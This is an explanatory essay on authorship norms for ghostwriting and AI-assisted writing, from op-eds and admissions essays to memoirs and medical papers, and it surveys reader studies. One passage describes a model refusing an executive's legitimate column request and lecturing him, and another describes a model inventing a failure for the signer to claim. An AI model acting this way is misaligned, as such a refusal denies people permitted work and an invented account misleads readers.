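# Teaching AI models the varying norms of authorship and acceptable ghostwriting

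## Authorship, ghostwriting and the choice a model faces

Ghostwriting is writing a text that another person will present under their own name. Politicians, executives and celebrities have long paid people to write their speeches, columns and memoirs. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, anyone can get much the same service from a language model. Whether it is wrong to sign the result depends on the signer's profession, what the text is for and who will read it. Authorship norms are the shared expectations that settle this. Institutions have written some of them down as rules, but many exist only as custom. A model asked to write for someone acts on one norm or another, whether or not its developer intended it to, and often has only a line or two of text to go on.

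### One request, three senders

Three people might send a chatbot the same request: "Write 800 words in my voice on what I learned from failure." A chief executive wants a newspaper column, a student wants a reflection that counts toward a grade, and a university applicant wants an admissions essay. A model could answer all three with nearly the same text.

The executive's use of a ghostwriter is the easiest to defend. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) reports that junior staff and outside PR firms have long written op-eds (opinion columns by people outside the newspaper's staff) for prominent people without disclosure. In August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller published a column in The Wall Street Journal against the Treasury secretary's interventions in the bond market, and readers suspected that he had used a chatbot. Druckenmiller confirmed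 that he had. "My name is on the piece. It's my message," he said in NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. The Journal's editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, defended him. Roush (2026), in *Much ado about artificial intelligence*, reprinted Gigot's reasoning that politicians and chief executives already employ speechwriters, and that what matters is the argument that the contributor "makes and stands behind".

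Different rules apply to the student. At the University of Glasgow, students commit academic misconduct if they submit AI-generated content as their own without acknowledging it, or if the AI's share is substantial. This still allows some use of AI. Cairnmillar Institute's *Student Guide to AI* (2026), from an Australian college, includes a sample declaration for a student who used AI on a reflective essay. Whether AI help is acceptable for a student depends on permission, the amount of help and disclosure, and the request includes no information about these.

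University applicants in Britain must now declare that nobody else, and no AI software, provided their personal statement. *A guide to using AI and ChatGPT with your personal statement*, from the admissions service UCAS, still lets them use a chatbot to brainstorm, plan a structure and check readability. The University of Hull's *Can I use AI to write my personal statement* (2026) says AI may serve "as a helper – not a ghost-writer". In the United States, the University of Notre Dame allows help with spelling, grammar and brainstorming, but warns that applicants may lose the offer if AI drafted their essay. The topic in the request matches a prompt in the Common Application, a form that many American universities share, which invites applicants to recount "a challenge, setback, or failure" and what they learned from it. College Transitions' *Common App Essay Prompts* gives the limit as 650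 words, so a request for 800 is weak evidence that the sender is not filling in that form, or has not read the instructions.

The three cases differ in how readers will use the text. Readers of the column want to know what the executive thinks, the teacher wants evidence that the student reflected, and the admissions officer wants some idea of the applicant. Even a single admissions office can want different things from different documents. Cardiff University's *Use of AI in the Admissions Process* allows applicants to use AI to help with a CV but requires them to acknowledge any AI-generated content in a research proposal.

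### What a signature claims

Authorship is better understood as a public claim to a text than as the act of writing it down. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) starts by defining the author as whoever wrote the text down, then gives counterexamples. Nobody becomes the author of the Bible by copying it out, and one author of a scientific paper may supply the ideas while another finds the words. The claim to authorship combines producing the words, taking credit for them and answering for the content, though these can be separated. Traditions differ in which of them they emphasize. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) ties intellectual property in English law to the Romantic picture of a sole creator, whose labor and originality make the text theirs. Non-fiction adds responsibility for the content. The Society of Professional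 Journalists' code, for instance, holds journalists responsible for the accuracy of their work.

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) similarly separates three roles in speech. The "animator" voices the words, the "author" chooses the sentiments and the wording, and the "principal" is the person whom the words commit. Goffman's "author" is narrower than the everyday word, since it covers only production. In casual conversation one person fills all three roles, but a political speech divides them. *Wordsmiths and the Business of Rhetoric* opens with a talk by Ted Sorensen, who wrote speeches for John F. Kennedy. Someone in the audience asked whether Sorensen had written Kennedy's most famous line, which begins "ask not". Sorensen replied, "Ask not." The audience laughed, presumably because they could guess who had written the line and didn't think Kennedy had cheated.

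In ghostwriting, one person writes the text and another gets the credit. Whoever takes the credit should also answer for the content, but sometimes they blame the ghostwriter instead. *What if I told you the 'AI slop' debate was over 100 years old?* (Anderson, 2026) recounts how the former homeland security secretary Kristi Noem blamed a ghostwriter for the passage in her memoir about meeting Kim Jong Un. A chatbot faces no consequences when it is blamed, so unless the signer answers for everything, nobody does.

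*Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) argues that a person can be an author of a paper without writing any of it. In its hypothetical example, Professor Smith gives a junior researcher a thesis, a rough structure and some citations, criticizes the draft, checks the revision and signs as senior author, but writes none of the text. Medical journals' usual criteria for authorship are a substantial contribution to the work, drafting or critical revision, final approval and accountability, and Smith meets all four. Professor Jones does the same with a language model in place of the junior researcher, and discloses it. The paper argues that if Smith is an author, so is Jones, and that anyone who wants to exclude Jones must rewrite the criteria and exclude Smith as well.

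The argument is hard to reject on its own terms, except that Smith's junior colleague also signs the paper and answers for it, while Jones answers alone. Jones's readers therefore have one fewer person vouching for the text. The argument also depends on the field already treating authorship as separate from writing. A course that assigns a graded reflection does not treat them as separate, so a student cannot use Smith's defense there.

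### Plagiarism, editing, translation and contract cheating

Plagiarism is presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own without their agreement or any acknowledgment. To an outsider, it can look just like ghostwriting. Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, asks why Joe Biden, in his 1988 presidential campaign, could use the words of paid speechwriters but not those of the British politician Neil Kinnock, a borrowing that drove him out of the race. In both cases Biden took credit for sentences that someone else had produced. But the speechwriters had agreed to give up the credit and Kinnock had not, and voters expect a candidate to have speechwriters. Melania Trump's 2016 convention speech involved both ghostwriting and plagiarism. Blum uses Goffman's terms to describe the speechwriter as the author and Trump as the animator and a principal. The scandal was about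 the sentences the speechwriter had taken from Michelle Obama, and hardly anyone objected to Trump having a speechwriter.

A ghostwriter's consent matters less when the writer is a machine. A chatbot has no recognized credit to give up, so whether ghostwriting is acceptable depends almost entirely on what readers expect. Some institutions have set explicit rules. The Common Application's fraud policy, which the University of Notre Dame adopts, puts passing off the substantive output of an AI as one's own in the same category as passing off another person's thoughts or language.

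Editing starts with a text the signer has already written, but it can gradually become ghostwriting. Who does the editing can matter as much as how much they change. NOTUS also reported on a Financial Times column by the economist Ricardo Hausmann. The newspaper later stated in a note that AI had condensed a longer draft and that its code prohibits AI in the writing process. It would not have added a note if a colleague had made the same cuts.

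Translators produce every word of the version that people read, and the original writer keeps the credit for the content. Readers don't feel deceived, because a translation is normally labeled as one. Goffman adds that a conference interpreter is often translating a speech that somebody else wrote for the speaker.

Contract cheating is having another party produce work that a student submits for assessment. It is mechanically the same as ghostwriting, since the writer agrees to the arrangement, often for money, and the client signs the work. It is wrong because of the text's purpose. A reflection is assigned only to provide evidence that the student reflected, which a ghostwritten one cannot do. A ghostwritten column on the bond market, by contrast, can still express the investor's real opinion.

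### A long unease

Ghostwriting is older than its English name. In July 1757 the French playwright Charles Collé noted in his journal that a man named Monnet was having a comic opera finished by one of his *nègres*, a racial term that likened the work to servitude. Word Histories' *notes on ‘to ghostwrite’ and on ‘ghostwriter’* (2025) gives this as the first record of that use in French, and traces the English adjective "ghost-written" to Arthur Ransome's *Bohemia in London* (1907). Ransome recalled "a great outcry" over "literary ghosting", which he defined as fraudulently passing off unknown writers' work under famous names. He wrote that agents got twenty to fifty pounds a volume and paid the actual writers like junior clerks. The noun followed in 1908, when a Nebraska newspaper described a New York "ghost" writer who earned about $5,000 a year from novels that society women signed. These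 dates rule out the popular story, repeated in Peacock's *A history of ghostwriting* (2024), that the American sports agent Christy Walsh coined the term.

Objections to passing off other people's work as one's own have changed less than the technology. Anderson describes a sculptor who went to court in the late nineteenth century to rebut the charge that an assistant, whom the press called a "ghost", had finished his works. The judge held that an artist may honestly accept some mechanical assistance, but that past a certain point it becomes dishonest. He said the sculptor had better make a bust on the spot. In 1953 an article in The American Scholar observed that scholars could use "ghostwriting" and "forgery" interchangeably.

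In February 2023, after a fatal shooting at Michigan State University, administrators at Vanderbilt University emailed their students about the importance of caring for one another. They disclosed in tiny type that the text was paraphrased from ChatGPT. Students were furious, and an apology and an ethics investigation followed. The disclosure did not help the administrators and may have hurt them, because readers of a message of sympathy want the sender to have put some effort into it.

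The 2026 dispute over a column by the financier Druckenmiller reopened the question of disclosure. Kennedy thinks newspapers should tell readers when a ghostwriter or AI wrote a chief executive's op-ed, and that this should count against the argument. The journalist Richard Tofel, whom Kennedy quotes, finds disclosure less pressing as long as editors know who or what did the writing, because readers roughly understand how such pieces are produced. Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is A-ok if you’re a billionaire*, objects that Druckenmiller came away unharmed while two novelists lost book deals over accusations of AI use. She wants every published text, including college essays, to carry a statement of what the AI did. Gigot's defense, that the ideas were Druckenmiller's own, also assumes that people can tell which ideas are theirs. Requarth (2026), in *Feels like thinking*, argues that people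 who write with AI may sincerely insist that the ideas are theirs without being able to know whether they are.

### Rules, approval and practice

"The norm for op-eds" can mean newspapers' written rules, what editors and readers approve of, or what contributors do. In late summer 2026, these three visibly differed.

The written rules were mostly strict. The New York Times barred AI from developing or drafting guest essays, and The Washington Post had guest writers confirm that they had not used it. Gigot allowed outside writers to draft with AI but forbade his own staff to do so. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Nieman Lab contacted 24 American newspapers, and no editor who replied would accept an AI-written op-ed.

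Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, describes a test of 310 guest pieces from the Times, the Post and the Journal with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text came from AI. Pangram labeled 10 of them as AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written. Of the flagged pieces, 12 had appeared in the Times and 17 in the Post, despite the rules. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the same detector on 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and found that about 9% were wholly or partly AI-generated.

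Such counts depend on the detector's accuracy, and two of the people behind the larger study work for Pangram, the company that makes it. Pangram's spokesperson puts its false positive rate at 0.01%, which would make even one mistake in 310 essays unlikely. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article* that a psychotherapist whose Times essay scored over 70% in November 2026 denied using AI at all. A university provost whose Post column scored 100% told Albergotti that the thinking was his and that ChatGPT had refined a few arguments and checked the grammar. The provost's dispute is partly about how much AI help still counts as editing, which no detector can determine.

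A survey measures what people approve of, a collection of policies records the rules, and a count of published texts shows what people do. Training a model on one of these does not teach it the other two.

### How a model comes to write or decline

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which includes both honor codes and ghostwritten memoirs. After this stage, the model can continue an essay in almost any voice, but it has no settled way of handling a request.

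The developer then collects preference data by having people compare two answers to the same request and record which is better. The developer uses these records to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, and adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. In the standard method, the difference between two scores represents the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. Suppose that 70 of 100 people shown the request about failure prefer a finished essay, and 30 prefer an offer to help with an outline. The essay's score is then higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The 30 may all have been teachers who pictured a student, but the score doesn't reflect that, and training pushes the model toward writing the essay for everybody. This problem is worst when requests come without context, as they often do. If the requests had named the sender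 and the purpose, the reward model could have learned to score the cases differently.

Two kinds of written instruction also shape the result. A specification is the developer's account of how the model should behave, and it can guide both the people who compare answers and the training itself. A system prompt usually comes from the business that deploys the model, and the model receives it before the user's first message. The same 800 words would have a very different context under a PR firm's system prompt than under a university tutoring service's. The model may then write the piece, ask what it is for, offer something smaller, or refuse, which is called a false refusal if the request was legitimate.

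A developer can get this wrong by teaching the model to apply one community's rule everywhere. If the model applies a university's rule, it refuses the executive's request, even though executives have used ghostwriters for generations, and it may also lecture the executive on honesty. It takes part in contract cheating if it writes the student's reflection under the rule for opinion pages.

A model can also fail by having no rule at all, which is easy to mistake for following the opinion page's standard. Gigot's standard lets someone else produce the words but requires that the ideas belong to the contributor. The sender asks for writing about what they learned from failure but never says what the failure was. A model with no rule will invent a failure, such as a bankruptcy, and an executive who signs that account breaks even the loosest of the three norms.

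## What people's judgments of assisted writing depend on

Vanderbilt's administrators disclosed ChatGPT's part in their condolence email and still angered students, while Druckenmiller's column disclosed nothing and his editor defended him. Disclosure is clearly only one of the things people judge. Experiments on readers and writers point to six:

- the amount of help, from a few corrected commas to the whole text
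- the kind of help: correction, wording or ideas
- the helper, who may be a colleague, a paid ghostwriter or a machine, and who may or may not have agreed to go unnamed
- the genre, such as a manual, a novel or an apology
- what readers rely on the signer for, such as accurate facts, real feeling or proof of ability
- whether readers know about the help

Genre and reliance are separate because readers can rely on the same genre for different things. A firm hiring an accountant reads a cover letter for its facts, while a firm hiring a copywriter also reads it as a sample of the applicant's prose.

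### The judgment as a function

The first five inputs produce a verdict:

verdict = f(amount, kind, helper, genre, reliance)

The verdict can be "allowed", "allowed if disclosed" or "not allowed". Disclosure, the sixth input, matters only in the second case, where a text passes only if readers know about the help.

A simple version of f compares what the helper supplied with what readers rely on the signer to supply. If the two don't overlap, the help is allowed. If they overlap but readers can still use the text once they know about the help, the help is allowed if disclosed. If the text is worthless to readers unless the signer supplied that part, the help is not allowed. This version is pieced together from separate experiments, none of which varied all the inputs at once.

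ChatGPT supplied much of the text of the Vanderbilt email, including the sentiments. The email was a message of sympathy, which students read as a sign that the administrators had thought about them. The administrators had left that part to ChatGPT, and the notice only confirmed this. The verdict is therefore "not allowed", whether or not the email includes the notice.

Suppose the same office had used ChatGPT in the same way to write instructions for a new room-booking system. ChatGPT would have helped as much as it did with the email, but students would rely on the steps being right and wouldn't expect sympathy. If the staff worked out the steps and ChatGPT only worded them, the help is allowed. If ChatGPT also supplied the steps, students have a reason to want to know, and the help is allowed if the office discloses it.

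### How much help, and what kind

He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, surveyed 155 employees of their own company, a multinational technology firm. Each respondent imagined writing something for work with a partner, either an AI system (77 respondents) or a human colleague (78). They then said who should get credit under 18 different divisions of the work. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −3 (the respondent is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is the sole author). At −2 the partner gets an acknowledgment but not authorship, at −1 the partner is second author, and at 0 the two are equal authors.

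| What the partner did | Average score, AI partner | Average score, human colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Revised tone and style | −1.83 | −1.45 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote about as much as the respondent | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Turned the respondent's notes into cohesive text | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Wrote everything | 2.05 | 2.70 |

Respondents gave more credit for more help, and more credit for changes to content than for changes to form. When asked what mattered most, they rated the type of contribution above the amount.

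The fifth row describes a ghostwriter's usual job, turning the signer's notes and ideas into prose. Respondents gave the writer about as much authorship as the signer, and more than they gave a partner who added new ideas. Under Gigot's standard for op-eds, a contributor needs to own only the argument, and the person who writes the words gets no public credit. Respondents also disagreed about this case more than about most others, with a standard deviation of 1.54 for the AI partner, so the average includes both people who would have only thanked the AI and people who would have made it the main author. The survey covered credit but not permission, and someone can believe that a speechwriter deserves half the credit for a speech and still see nothing wrong with the politician delivering it without naming the speechwriter.

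Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2024), in *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, asked 602 people about an author who had written a short novel with a low, medium or high degree of help from a human or an AI. As the help increased, participants saw the author as less of an author, less of a creator and less responsible for the text. This reduced responsibility is awkward when the helper is a chatbot, because a chatbot can't take responsibility in the author's place.

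In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that readers rated the quality of both argumentative essays and stories lower when they knew AI had helped, especially if it had generated new content rather than corrected the text. Knowing about the help also often made readers disagree more with one another.

How the writer worked with the AI matters too. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave each of 727 US residents one vignette, a short invented case, and asked whether disclosure was necessary. The vignettes varied four features of the process, each at a high or a low level:

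- replaceability, or whether the writer could have produced something similar without AI
- effort
- intentionality, or how firmly the writer steered the AI toward a plan
- directness, or how much AI text went into the final version nearly unchanged

In a case where readers split evenly on whether disclosure is needed, about 72% would call for it if the writer had instead pasted the AI's text in directly, by the study's estimates. About 32% would if the writer could have managed without AI, and about 22% would if the writer had steered the AI closely. The writer's effort made no detectable difference.

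This puts close steering alongside light editing, among the kinds of help that readers least need to be told about. It also fits *Authorship Without Writing*, in which Professor Jones supplies the thesis and criticizes the drafts. But participants were told in every vignette in the study that no rule forbade AI, so the study can show what moves a case between "allowed" and "allowed if disclosed", not what makes it "not allowed".

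### Whether human and AI ghostwriters face one standard

People seem to hold the signer to the same standard whether a person or an AI helped. In the experiment by Formosa and colleagues, participants credited the novelist with less authorship for getting help, and the reduction was the same when the help came from a person as when it came from an AI. But they gave a human assistant more authorship, creatorship and responsibility than an AI that did the same work, and thought it more important to disclose the human's help.

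The employees surveyed by He and colleagues also gave AI less credit for most contributions, although the gaps for new ideas and for turning notes into text were too small to be conclusive. A drawback of the survey's scale is that it runs from one partner to the other, so any credit that respondents withheld from the AI automatically went to themselves. Formosa's team used separate ratings for the author and the assistant, and found that the author got no more credit when the assistant was a machine, so some of the credit that a human helper would have received went to nobody.

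Respondents gave several reasons for crediting AI less. Some saw it as a tool like a spell checker, and others thought the person who wrote the prompts had earned more of the credit. One pointed out that readers sometimes want to contact an author, and asked how they would reach an AI.

The oldest evidence on this question comes from *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023). In July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, the researchers had 30 people produce postcards from New York and post them on a website under any byline they liked. Each person wrote one card alone. For the others, they edited a card written by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, chose one of three GPT-3 cards, or accepted the only one offered. Participants tended to say that the AI-written cards belonged to the AI, even after editing them. Yet only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the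 byline under each of the three AI methods. The researchers named this gap between private belief and public claim the AI ghostwriter effect.

A second experiment, in December 2022, checked whether people treat human ghostwriters the same way. Each of 96 participants received one card supposedly written by an AI and one supposedly written by a person called Sasha, though GPT-3 had written them all. This time participants picked the byline from a menu, and 71 credited the AI while 79 credited the human. The paper reports this gap as highly significant, but a difference of eight people among 96 is too small to produce the test statistic it gives, so the result is only suggestive. Nearly as many participants said such credit should be mandatory for AI help (59) as for human help (63). One participant who wanted to credit human ghostwriters explained, "we don't want to hurt their feelings, right?"

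Judgments also depend on whether a human source gave permission. Brake, Lee and Friedman, in the journal *Open Mind*, ran five experiments with 1,705 people about a poet who enters a contest with a poem taken, without credit, from a friend, ChatGPT or a little-known poetry blog. In the first three experiments, participants judged copying from the blog most harshly and saw little difference between the friend and ChatGPT. The more the poet copied, the worse they thought it was. In the last two, which added permission, participants were harsher if the friend or blogger had refused, but ChatGPT's refusal made no difference. When every source had agreed, the differences between sources disappeared.

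These results reflect two objections to plagiarism. One is that it harms the person who wrote the poem, which depends on whether that person consented. The other is that the poet who copies it gets praise or a prize for someone else's work. These participants thought a chatbot can't be harmed by losing credit, but a poet who copies from one still gets undeserved credit. Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier (2025) reached a similar explanation from a wider set of cases. They found that people's moral judgments of plagiarism, ghostwriting and AI-generated content varied with how much reputation the wrong person gained.

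The helper therefore belongs among the factors mainly because a human helper has a claim to credit and to a say in the matter. Replacing the human with a machine removes those claims but doesn't give the signer a better claim to the text.

The experiments that measure how much readers' trust falls after they learn about AI help mostly compare an assisted writer with an unassisted one. They leave out writers who used a human ghostwriter, so some of what looks like distrust of AI could be distrust of any help. The Vanderbilt case lacks this comparison too. Universities commonly have staff draft messages for senior administrators, and students might have accepted a condolence email written by a communications officer. They might also have felt that the officer, at least, had been upset by the shooting.

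### Apologies, letters and manuals

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, tested the effect of genre most directly. They recruited 261 people in Japan and used 18 texts, three for each of six purposes: to convince, interact, reflect, describe, explore and imagine. Participants read a text and rated its author. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited between 0% and 100% of it, highlighted those sentences and asked for new ratings. AI had written all the texts and the stated shares were invented, so the quality of the writing couldn't explain the changes in ratings.

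Readers rated an author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable the larger the AI's supposed share of the writing. Writers of personal messages, such as a thank-you letter or a note to a friend in the hospital, lost the most. Compared with writers of descriptive texts such as an encyclopedia entry, they lost roughly an extra half point per question on caring and likability and an extra third of a point on trustworthiness, on seven-point scales, but they lost less on competence. Readers thought the letter writers were colder and less sincere, but not incapable.

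The extra loss of perceived caring in personal messages did not grow detectably with the AI's share, which suggests that in some genres even slight help is too much. After reading an apology letter that was supposedly 10% AI, one participant wrote, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere." Another, who read the note to the friend in the hospital, wanted a few encouraging words in the sender's own voice. By contrast, a participant who learned that AI had edited about 10% of some equipment instructions assumed it had filled in gaps and didn't change the rating.

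The six categories are somewhat imprecise. Persuasive writing included the apology letter along with a campaign speech and a comment on a news article. Readers were fairly tolerant of AI in persuasive writing on average, but they may have reacted much worse to the apology.

*The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, by Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, cites a 2023 study of apologies by Glikson and Asscher with a similar result. Readers found apology emails less authentic when the sender had used AI tools, and were less willing to forgive. People forgive partly because they believe the sender is sorry, so help with the wording can spoil an apology even if every fact in it is true.

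None of these experiments used wedding vows or eulogies. If people's judgments depend on reliance, they would probably judge assisted vows as they judge assisted apologies, since the listener wants to hear what the speaker has resolved to do. Judgments of assisted eulogies are harder to predict because mourners want the speaker's own grief and memories but also an account of the dead person's life, and a relative or a chatbot could help with that account without anyone feeling cheated.

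Two of the other studies found no effect of genre. The study by He and colleagues compared academic, professional and technical writing, and the one by Fang and colleagues compared texts meant to evaluate the writer, to teach and to entertain. Neither included a personal message, where Nakano's team found the largest losses. Fang's vignettes also stated that no rule forbade AI, which removed much of the usual difference between a school application and a blog post. These results suggest that genre makes little difference among fairly impersonal texts once the rules are the same, but they don't show whether this also holds for personal messages such as letters of condolence.

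Effort may follow the same pattern. It didn't affect whether Fang's participants thought disclosure was necessary, but 103 of the 929 comments Nakano's team analyzed complained that the author had put in too little effort or let AI do the thinking. These findings are compatible, because a reader can think less of a lazy writer without believing that the writer has a special duty to disclose.

### What disclosure costs

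Readers want to know when a writer has used AI, but they think less of the writer when they find out. Sahebi and colleagues showed 547 people a work email or a social media post in favor of remote work, signed by someone called JT. The researchers told them that JT had written it alone, had used AI to refine it, or had left it entirely to AI. Participants who were told AI was involved found the text less trustworthy and less authentic, and were less willing to rely on what it said. Participants also said that disclosing AI use was important, but writers who notice both reactions have a reason not to disclose it.

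In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans report the largest set of experiments, 16 studies of creative writing with 27,491 people. Participants read AI-written samples believing that the writer was a human, an AI or a human with AI help. Knowing about the AI lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, or about a third of a point for a story that would otherwise have scored 5 out of 7. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, giving the AI human traits and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. Much of it came from readers finding the work less authentic.

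Their first draft, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), reported a penalty for emotional first-person poems but no meaningful penalty for short stories. In later experiments, they found the penalty across creative writing generally. This is a reason for caution about any single small study in this field, including those that found no effect of genre.

In both projects the researchers, not the writer, revealed the AI's role, so the experiments measure how readers react to knowing about the help. They can't show whether a writer who admits to it does better or worse than one who hides it and gets caught. A lower rating also doesn't mean that readers think the writer did something wrong. A disclosed AI story can be acceptable and still be a little less admired, so researchers need to measure separately whether the help is acceptable given the writing's function and how much readers admire the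 result.

Readers and writers also disagree about when writers should disclose AI help. In the study by Fang and colleagues, when the AI took the lead, the odds of calling disclosure necessary were about 80% lower for people who imagined being the writer than for people who imagined being the reader. When the writer steered the AI closely, the estimated gap almost vanished, because readers cared less about disclosure while writers, if anything, cared slightly more. Unfortunately, this means readers most want disclosure when the AI has led the writing, which is when writers see the least need for it.

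Whether writers credit AI may depend as much on the form they fill in as on their principles. In the postcard experiments by Draxler and colleagues, less than a quarter of people credited the AI when they had to type a byline into an empty box, and about three quarters did when "AI" was on a menu. The two experiments differed in other ways, but a jump of that size suggests many people leave AI out because nothing prompts them to include it.

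Fang and Lee (2025), in *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?*, list further influences on writers, such as the chance that readers will notice the AI's work, the penalty for a false claim, and how often other people disclose. These help explain what writers do, but they don't belong in the function. For example, a ghostwritten reflection for a course is no more acceptable when the teacher is unlikely to notice it.

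### Whose judgments these are

Each group of readers has its own version of f, and the experiments have sampled only a few groups. Fang's participants all lived in the United States, and Nakano's were on a Japanese crowdsourcing platform. All 96 participants in Draxler's second experiment were native English speakers, with 41 living in Britain, 25 in South Africa and 15 in Canada. He et al. surveyed the staff of one company, 63% of them in the Americas, and excluded anyone who had never used generative AI. Almost a third of those respondents developed, designed or studied such systems as part of their job.

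Familiarity with AI probably affects how people judge assisted writing. Nakano and colleagues found that readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of it, and some even thought better of the author. If the difference comes from experience, judgments should soften as more people use these tools, and results from 2022 or 2023 may already overstate how harshly readers judge. But people who like AI may also be more likely to learn about it, in which case wider use would change judgments less.

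Judgments also vary by country, though the evidence for this is thinner. Earp, Porsdam Mann, Liu and colleagues asked people in several countries, including Britain, China and Singapore, how much credit or blame someone deserves for a text produced with a language model. Participants generally gave more credit for a good result to users of a personalized model than to users of a standard one. British participants also blamed people who had used any model more for a harmful text than people who had used none. Chinese participants partly departed from the general pattern on blame.

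The samples also provide little evidence about the people who decide whether a particular text is acceptable, such as teachers, admissions officers and opinion editors. Most of these studies asked members of the general public on survey websites. Their answers are better evidence about how a stranger would take an apology or a short story than about what a university would do with an assignment.

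## How the rules differ between professions

Surveys of the public seldom reach the people who decide whether a text is acceptable, but many of their institutions have published rules. These rules differ, and the purpose of each text helps explain why. A president can read out a speech that an aide wrote. A professor who signs a drug company's trial report they didn't work on breaks the rules of medical journals, and a business that sells an essay to a student in England commits a crime.

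### Speeches and corporate statements

Custom governs political speechwriting more than any written code. Aides draft the speech, other officials check it, and the politician approves and delivers it. Listeners accept this because the politician is speaking for an office. When a foreign minister promises aid, other governments want to know whether the promise binds the country. A text cleared by several departments is better evidence that it does than one the minister wrote alone.

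American company law also separates writing from responsibility. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive of a listed company doesn't have to write its annual and quarterly reports, but must certify that they have reviewed each one and that, as far as they know, it contains no materially false statement.

The custom for official statements doesn't cover messages that readers take as personal, such as Vanderbilt's condolence email, even when an office sends them.

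### Memoirs and business books

Readers of a celebrity's memoir rely on the celebrity for the memories and opinions, and publishers have long let somebody else write the prose. The contract usually determines whether the ghostwriter's name appears on the cover.

Chatbots have complicated ghostwriting, because a client who pays for a human writer may get a machine's prose. In April 2026, eight people from the trade, convened by the agency Gotham Ghostwriters, responded with *AI Guidelines for Ghostwriting*. The main rule is that writers should tell clients and publishers how they use AI. Clients should likewise disclose any AI-generated source material they hand over. A checklist ranks uses of AI roughly from least to most likely to bother a client. It starts with chores such as transcribing interviews and checking grammar, continues through research and brainstorming to outlines and first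 drafts, and ends with text that nobody will revise. Only unrevised text carries a warning. The group also rejects blanket instructions to avoid AI, since ordinary grammar checkers and web searches now include it.

The reasons are mostly commercial and practical. The US Copyright Office does not protect material generated entirely by AI, so a publisher that buys an unrevised AI manuscript may be unable to stop others from copying it. A client's private recollections may be used to train AI models if the writer uploads them to a chatbot. Chatbots also invent facts and quotations, and the guidelines hold writer and client jointly responsible for accuracy.

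The guidelines don't require anyone to tell a memoir's readers about the ghostwriter or the ghostwriter's chatbot, so readers may never learn of either. This is defensible as long as the memories are the client's own, but a chatbot that fills a gap in the client's notes with a plausible childhood scene has supplied more than prose. Only the client can reliably catch this, so the client's review of the draft matters more than it did with a human ghostwriter, who could call and ask about the gap.

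For *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI*, Ivanova, Fedorova and Artemova (2025) surveyed 301 freelance writers and found that 73% used AI chatbots, most of them often or almost always. When unsure whose work the result was, these writers tended to claim full authorship. The respondents came from Toloka, a platform where freelancers write training material for AI systems, so they may be more comfortable with chatbots than the average memoir ghostwriter.

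### Medical and scientific papers

A scientific paper's authors vouch for what they did and found, and other people act on it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets out the most influential rules in medicine in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. An author must meet four criteria: contribute substantially to the design of the work or to collecting, analyzing or interpreting the data; draft the paper or critically revise it; approve the final version; and be accountable for the work. Under these criteria, Professor Smith can sign a paper without writing any of it.

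The byline must also include everyone who meets all four criteria. Anyone who meets the first criterion should get the chance to take part in drafting, review and approval, so a lead researcher can't exclude a colleague who collected the data by never showing them a draft. Someone who only helped with the writing belongs in the acknowledgments.

Authorship violations in research publishing include ghost, guest and gift authorship. In ghost authorship, a paper doesn't credit someone who contributed to it. In guest authorship, the byline includes a prominent person who did not do the research, often to improve the chance of publication. Gift authorship is credit given as a favor, for example to a supervisor or to a junior colleague who needs publications. Ghost and guest authorship often occur together. *Understanding Authorship in a Changing World*, a guide from the American Medical Writers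 Association, gives an example in which a drug company sponsors a trial and hires an agency to help produce the manuscript, and the listed scientists don't meet the criteria for authorship. The guide also mentions a ghost-authored article about Redux, a diet pill later linked to dozens of deaths. The article involved a University of Wisconsin professor.

Medical journals are stricter about ghostwriting than book publishers because the ghostwriter may be working for the company that makes the drug. A doctor who sees an independent professor's name on a trial report assumes that someone without a stake in the drug has judged the data. If the company's agency wrote the paper and the professor only signed it, that assumption is false. Journals still accept professional medical writers, provided that the paper acknowledges them and discloses who paid them.

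The committee treats AI similarly. Authors should disclose AI use in both the cover letter and the paper, describing writing help in the acknowledgments and data analysis in the methods. They can't list a chatbot as an author, because it can't take responsibility for the work. The committee expanded this guidance in January 2026. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that journals may treat nondisclosure as misconduct in some circumstances. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* describes grammar correction as generally acceptable but leaves generated content to be judged "in the context of the work", which offers little guidance to an author who wants to use a chatbot for the introduction.

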